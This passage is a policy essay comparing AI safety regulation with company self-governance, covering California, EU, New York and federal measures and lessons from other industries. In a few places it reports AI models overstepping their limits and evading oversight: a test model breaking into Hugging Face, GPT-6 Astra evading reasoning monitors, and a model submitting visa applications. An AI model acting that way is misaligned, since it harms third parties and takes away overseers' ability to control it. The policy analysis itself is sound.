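Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Code doesn't require that a breach injure anyone, whereas California's definition does. It is unclear whether the five-day deadline would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because the AI Act's rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

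Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53. The largest possible fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

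### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, was tougher than California's law. It would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

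The amended act drops the ban and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change lets developers use one document in both states, but it also removes the only rule in any of these state laws that would have made some releases illegal because they were dangerous.

New York still differs from California in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will also oversee the law and can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general.

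The department already supervises banks and insurers, whose internal controls regulators routinely examine. It could in principle ask AI developers for similar detail about who approves a release and what evidence the approvers see. Its choices about rules and staff will therefore affect how much the act requires in practice.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It also has a voluntary Preparedness Framework.

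Keeping a compliance document separate from the main safety policy affects what a state can enforce. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its official framework, but OpenAI decides which of its promises to include in it. The compliance document requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, "informed by" recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on who makes deployment decisions. The state could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding, but OpenAI could reply that the appendix only provides background. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, so the same question arises for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

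The law has nevertheless widened what OpenAI assesses. METR lists four risks that the EU Code always requires companies to examine: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for manipulation or loss of control. The compliance document sets three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second if, among other things, it can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes do this when testers told it to. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and doesn't tie a particular safeguard to each.

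Coverage of internal models is less consistent. OpenAI applies the document's risk assessments to models it has released, and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get round human oversight. This wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would have assessed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in beforehand.

OpenAI has also divided legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of the models in the EU, so its board oversees systemic risk there. Its directors have good reason to ask difficult questions, because their company could face the Commission's fines. But the research and the main release decisions happen elsewhere in the group, and the document gives the Irish board no explicit power to refuse a release. To stop one, the board would presumably have to persuade the parent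 company, which could replace its directors.

At least once a year, OpenAI must assess whether the document is still adequate. If it finds that it hasn't followed the EU Code, it has promised to draw up a plan to correct this. OpenAI does this assessment itself, whereas Anthropic has a yearly outside review.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

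Basu describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light-touch. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" resemble the three lines of defence, with a board above them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the administration announced no means of enforcing these steps. The accord allows for them to be made law later.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force's first "action" came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

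The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also announce a timetable for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

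OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety and work with outside evaluators, so the accord requires little new from them. It could change more at SpaceX, since xAI's published policy didn't specify who decides on a release.

The quality of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's approach a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one.

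A separate voluntary scheme for vetting models before release is harder to judge. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, so outsiders can't tell whether the government could object to a release under the scheme, or what would happen if it did.

### What the federal bills would move to the government

Three proposals in Congress would replace some of these promises with law. None had passed by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. Their prospects are uncertain because Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

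Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mainly move the checking of companies' governance to licensed outside organisations. Under the July 2026 text (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), they would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance practices and risk monitoring were adequate. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. Licensing would also partly answer Desai's question about auditors. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the assessors would have to judge for themselves what is adequate.

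Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI's leadership, for example, could still reject a model that its advisers supported, but could no longer release an advanced model without that approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these officials would have a legal right to be there. The draft would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, which would give it part of the companies' control over what to train.

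The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for its losses, and the developer would have a financial reason to control its models during testing as well as after release. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. At the pace of its autumn releases, OpenAI could release about seven more models in that time.

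## Company governance compared with outside regulation

The bills in Congress would let officials make some decisions that companies now make themselves. Whether that would make AI safer depends on how much the officials would know, how quickly they could act, and whether they could reach the companies that take the least care.

### Four arrangements

Under *self-governance*, a company writes its own rules, and no regulator can punish it for ignoring them. *Management-based regulation* requires a company by law to study its risks and write a plan for reducing them, but leaves most of the plan's content to the company. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice are mainly of this kind. With a *fixed standard*, the regulator tells every company what to do or what result to achieve, such as how well to protect a model's weights. With *approval before release*, a company can't put a model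 on sale until a regulator agrees.

| | Self-governance | Management-based regulation | Fixed standards | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The company knows most and shares what it likes | The company knows most but must explain its plan | The regulator must know beforehand what works | The regulator must understand each model |
| Speed | The company can change its rules in a day | The company can update its plan without a new law | Quick to check, slow to change | Each release waits for officials |
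| Independence | The company judges itself | The company decides, and outsiders can inspect | Outsiders set the standard, but the company may run the tests | Officials decide, often on the company's evidence |
| Enforcement | Bad publicity or protests by staff | Penalties for a missing plan or a broken promise | Penalties for missing the standard | No lawful release without consent |
| Careless companies | Can stay out | Must take part, but may write a weak plan | Must meet the same minimum as everyone else | Officials can refuse them, if they need that country's market |

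Regulators often combine specific requirements with plans that companies write themselves. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a National Academies study of safety rules for pipelines and offshore oil, gives American pipelines as an example. Engineers understand how steel corrodes, so the rules prescribe a particular protection against it. The danger from people digging nearby depends on where a pipe runs, so each operator also writes its own plan to prevent such damage. Britain and Norway require offshore operators to write their own safety plans and convince the regulator that the plans are sound before work begins. A country could likewise let AI developers design their own safeguards but require approval before release.

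Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI. They think AI systems and their uses are too varied, and change too quickly, for fixed rules to be the main approach. For instance, a ban on using race as an input might not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes. The ban could even stop developers from finding the discrimination. Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only while somebody holds the other end. For well-understood dangers, they would still accept fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis helpline to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

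Their argument covers all of AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software. It is weaker for the few companies that build the most advanced models, because they train similar systems and have had similar failures. For example, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran cyberattack tests in July 2026 without adequate live monitoring. A rule requiring monitoring would have been easy to write and fairly easy to check, but nobody could write an equally clear rule about how much deception in a model is too much.

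Regulators need the most expertise when they must approve companies' safety plans. According to the National Academies, the British and Norwegian offshore regulators employed relatively large expert staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities. Their American counterpart had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and these inspectors had traditionally worked through checklists. The American pipeline regulator struggled to hire people who could judge a company's safety plan, partly because the industry paid more. An AI regulator would find it even harder to compete with companies for staff. But there are only a few leading developers, so it could assign several experts to each.

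Canada's energy regulator reported that, with the staff it had, one audit of a management system could take nearly a year. That is far too long for AI companies that release new models every few months.

Self-governance is weakest against careless companies. The whole industry often suffers when one firm causes a scandal, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, so each firm has a reason to leave the effort to others. Compulsory rules reach more companies, but some will look for ways around them. One study cited by the National Academies found small firms storing hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the amount that required a risk plan, which left some of the chemicals in unsafe conditions. An AI developer could similarly keep its training just below a legal threshold for computing power.

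### When an honest calculation favours release

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model now has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The company would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Delaying the release until the danger is gone would cost $50 million.

The expected harm from release is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Delay would cost $50 million, so society would be better off waiting. But the company expects to lose only $10 million by releasing, which is $40 million less than it would lose by waiting. Better tests wouldn't change this, because the company would still lose less by releasing even if its staff estimated the risk perfectly and reported it honestly. It would have reason to wait only if it cared about other people's losses or somebody made it pay for them.

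| What the company would pay | Its expected loss from releasing now | Its cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of any harm | $10 million | Release |
| All of the harm | $100 million | Delay |
| All of the harm, but it goes bankrupt after paying $3 billion | $30 million | Release |
| A tenth of the harm, plus a $1.5 billion fine if harm occurs | $25 million | Release |
| A tenth of the harm, plus a certain $50 million fine for releasing early | $60 million | Delay |

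Liability changes the company's choice if the company has to pay for more than half of the harm. A fine imposed only after a disaster would have to exceed $4 billion, because the company expects to pay it once in a hundred such releases. A fine for the early release itself would need to be a little over $40 million if the company were sure to pay it, or $80 million if the regulator caught half of such releases. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would make almost no difference.

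The National Academies list bankruptcy, insurance and legal caps on damages among the things that weaken liability in practice. Insurance weakens it if the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is. But an insurer that charged this company a premium of $100 million for releasing now, and nothing extra for waiting, would give it a good reason to wait. Managers may also give little weight to losses that are likely to come after they leave.

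The calculation leaves out a lot:

- Nobody knows the probability. A company that would pay for all the harm, but thought the chance was 0.4%, would expect to lose $40 million and would still release.
- Delay may not remove the whole danger. If it only halved the risk, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm and cost the same amount.
- The company's cost of delay isn't the same as society's. A competitor may gain the sales that the company loses, while customers may lose more than $50 million in benefits.
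- A competitor may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, so that waiting prevents less harm.
- Money can't repair some kinds of harm. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning court or company to pay compensation.

The last of these is the best argument for acting before release instead of relying on liability. A company can also care about more than its own losses. As public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully take the full $100 million into account, but they don't have to.

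### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

American chemical manufacturers set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and the industry's reputation collapsed. The main trade association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste, for example, but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, with no outside check. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

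King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme by following 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry. Firms that joined the programme tended to pollute more than similar firms that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

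The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member of Responsible Care could therefore have cut its pollution and credited the programme, even though firms outside it were doing at least as well. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded some firms from scrutiny, because outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones. But they studied only toxic emissions. Members may have improved more in other areas, such as preventing accidents, or may have reported their emissions more carefully.

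AI safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in that they mostly describe procedures, companies largely assess themselves, and a company earns some credit for signing up to a shared commitment before it has done anything. The main difference is that American chemical plants had to report their emissions every year, so researchers could eventually check what the programme had achieved. There is no such measure for the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe.

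The trade association later required its members to have outsiders certify their management systems. King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes have outside pressure behind them, such as a threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

### Compulsory planning

During the 1990s, fourteen American states passed laws on toxic chemicals that required companies to plan. The Massachusetts law was typical, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006). Firms had to study how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they didn't have to follow the plan.

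The laws seem to have worked anyway. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants that were subject to these laws with plants that were not, in a sample of just over 31,000. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that they cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

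This study is the best evidence here for laws like SB 53, because it had a comparison group and a measurable outcome. But it relies on plants' own reports, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The effect may also fade, since the National Academies found signs that planning turns into paperwork at some firms once they have fixed the easy problems.

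AI developers probably wouldn't respond in the same way. Coglianese and Nash explain that a compulsory plan can lead managers to discover changes that reduce pollution and save money, which gives them a reason to make those changes. Many AI safeguards cost money, since monitoring uses extra computing power and a delayed release loses sales. People at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised doubted that planning rules alone could make firms invest heavily or change their business strategy.

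Voluntary planning has a worse record. Roughly 300 firms joined a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched with the metal-finishing industry in 1998. They reported improvements, but many of these had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude from this and similar cases that voluntary schemes can't replace compulsory ones.

### Nuclear operators

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants and tells them what to improve. Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

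King and Lenox point out that INPO had advantages the chemical industry lacked. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed it. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Rees's study is less conclusive than Bennear's because it describes one institution without a comparison group. Government rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. The case is good evidence that an industry body can work alongside a strong regulator, but not that it can replace one.

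Like nuclear operators, leading AI developers are few and share the blame for each other's accidents, but they compete more fiercely. An electricity company that served its own region lost little by telling a distant one how it had fixed a safety problem, whereas an AI developer might reveal how it trains its models by doing the same. American AI developers also have no regulator that can order them to stop, so an industry body would have nobody to turn to if a member ignored it.

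### Boeing's delegated checks

The United States requires government approval for every new type of airliner, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX passed this process in 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, flight-control software responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

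A US House committee reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did the delegated checks, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then tightened the rules on delegation.

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it almost $19 billion. Even a company with that much to lose can make a disastrous decision if its employees don't recognise the danger or don't tell the people who could stop it, so liability alone can't prevent such decisions.

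The accidents show how a regulator's approval can become mostly a formality. Delegation can still work, since flying became extremely safe under the same system. Officials who had to approve an AI model would face a similar temptation to rely on the developer's tests and staff, and they would have less to compare the results with than aviation regulators, who have detailed technical standards and decades of accident data. Regulators also can't recall a model whose weights are public, whereas the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country.

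### The arguments in AI policy

Supporters of relying on companies say officials know too little and rules go out of date too quickly. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports the point about speed. The company changed its monitoring and its procedures for stopping work within a few months, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take much longer to come into force. A slow regulator can also do harm by delaying useful models. Officials may be too cautious because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but is unlikely to notice a medical discovery they delayed.

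Companies have also stopped work without a law requiring it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model. If a developer already has expert staff, good information and leaders willing to wait, a regulator might add little except delay.

Company rules can also go out of date. OpenAI had a model at the Critical level before it finished revising its framework for such models. Governments can also build expertise. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attempt attacks that had not appeared in OpenAI's own test. In that case, the institute was limited by its lack of power to delay the release rather than by a lack of knowledge.

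Critics of self-governance mainly object that companies judge their own products while racing against rivals. Honest staff only partly answer this objection, as the calculation above shows. A rule that applies to every developer would also address the companies' own complaint that pausing alone achieves little. A developer could then be careful without falling behind, because its competitors would have to follow the same rule. But this works only where the law applies. A strict national rule could still leave developers abroad free to release their models, and some of them publish the weights.

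These arguments support different arrangements for different decisions. Companies see new kinds of fault first and can change their methods within days, so they are better placed to decide how to look for them. But because they keep much of the benefit of taking a risk and bear only some of the harm, they are badly placed to decide how much risk strangers should bear. Fixed standards make most sense for well-understood precautions, such as monitoring dangerous tests. Requiring outside approval is easiest to justify when a mistake could be catastrophic or impossible to undo.

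### Regulating the developer and licensing its auditors

Some proposals would regulate the developer as an organisation instead of one model at a time. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested applying rules to companies based on features such as their spending on AI research. The rules could cover security, internal use and testing, including tests on models that a company never plans to sell. One such model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

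A threshold based on spending would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Good procedures also don't guarantee that a particular model is safe, so a regulator might still need a separate check for the most dangerous releases.

The government could also license private organisations to do the checking. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in 2019, in which the government would set the results it wanted and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find better methods and could pay experts more than a public agency can. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would work on a similar principle.

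Developers might choose the most lenient private regulators, as they might with the auditors in the White House accord. The government would have to check the regulators' work and be willing to take away their licences, which would still require skilled officials. For example, the American offshore oil regulator required operators to hire independent auditors because it had trouble hiring enough of its own, but the National Academies note that it then had to be able to evaluate the auditors and those who accredited them.

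Licensing would improve on the present arrangements only if developers couldn't replace an auditor who criticised them. A government could assign auditors to companies, or require companies to get its consent before dismissing one. Auditors would also need a way to report urgent findings to someone who could stop a release. King and Lenox think self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties, which an auditor who can only write a report cannot do.

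### The lack of a direct comparison

No known study directly compares company governance with outside regulation in AI. Coglianese and Crum argue for one approach but don't test it against another. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* found that even older industries lacked systematic research on which type of regulation works best under which conditions, and that claims about these types were too often anecdotal.

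Such a study would be hard to do in AI. Bennear could compare plants in states with planning laws to plants in states without them. But the leading AI developers are few, and most sell the same models in California, New York and Europe, so there is no similar group of unregulated companies to compare them with. Catastrophes are also too rare for their number to be a useful measure.

Researchers could study warning signs instead. The National Academies recommend that regulators and companies in dangerous industries collect data on near misses. For AI, these might include escapes from test environments that caused no damage, or serious alerts that nobody answered in time. If developers had to report such events in the same way to an outside body, researchers could see whether companies stopped them faster after a new law took effect. They would have to start collecting the data before then,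 because stricter reporting could otherwise look like an increase in danger.
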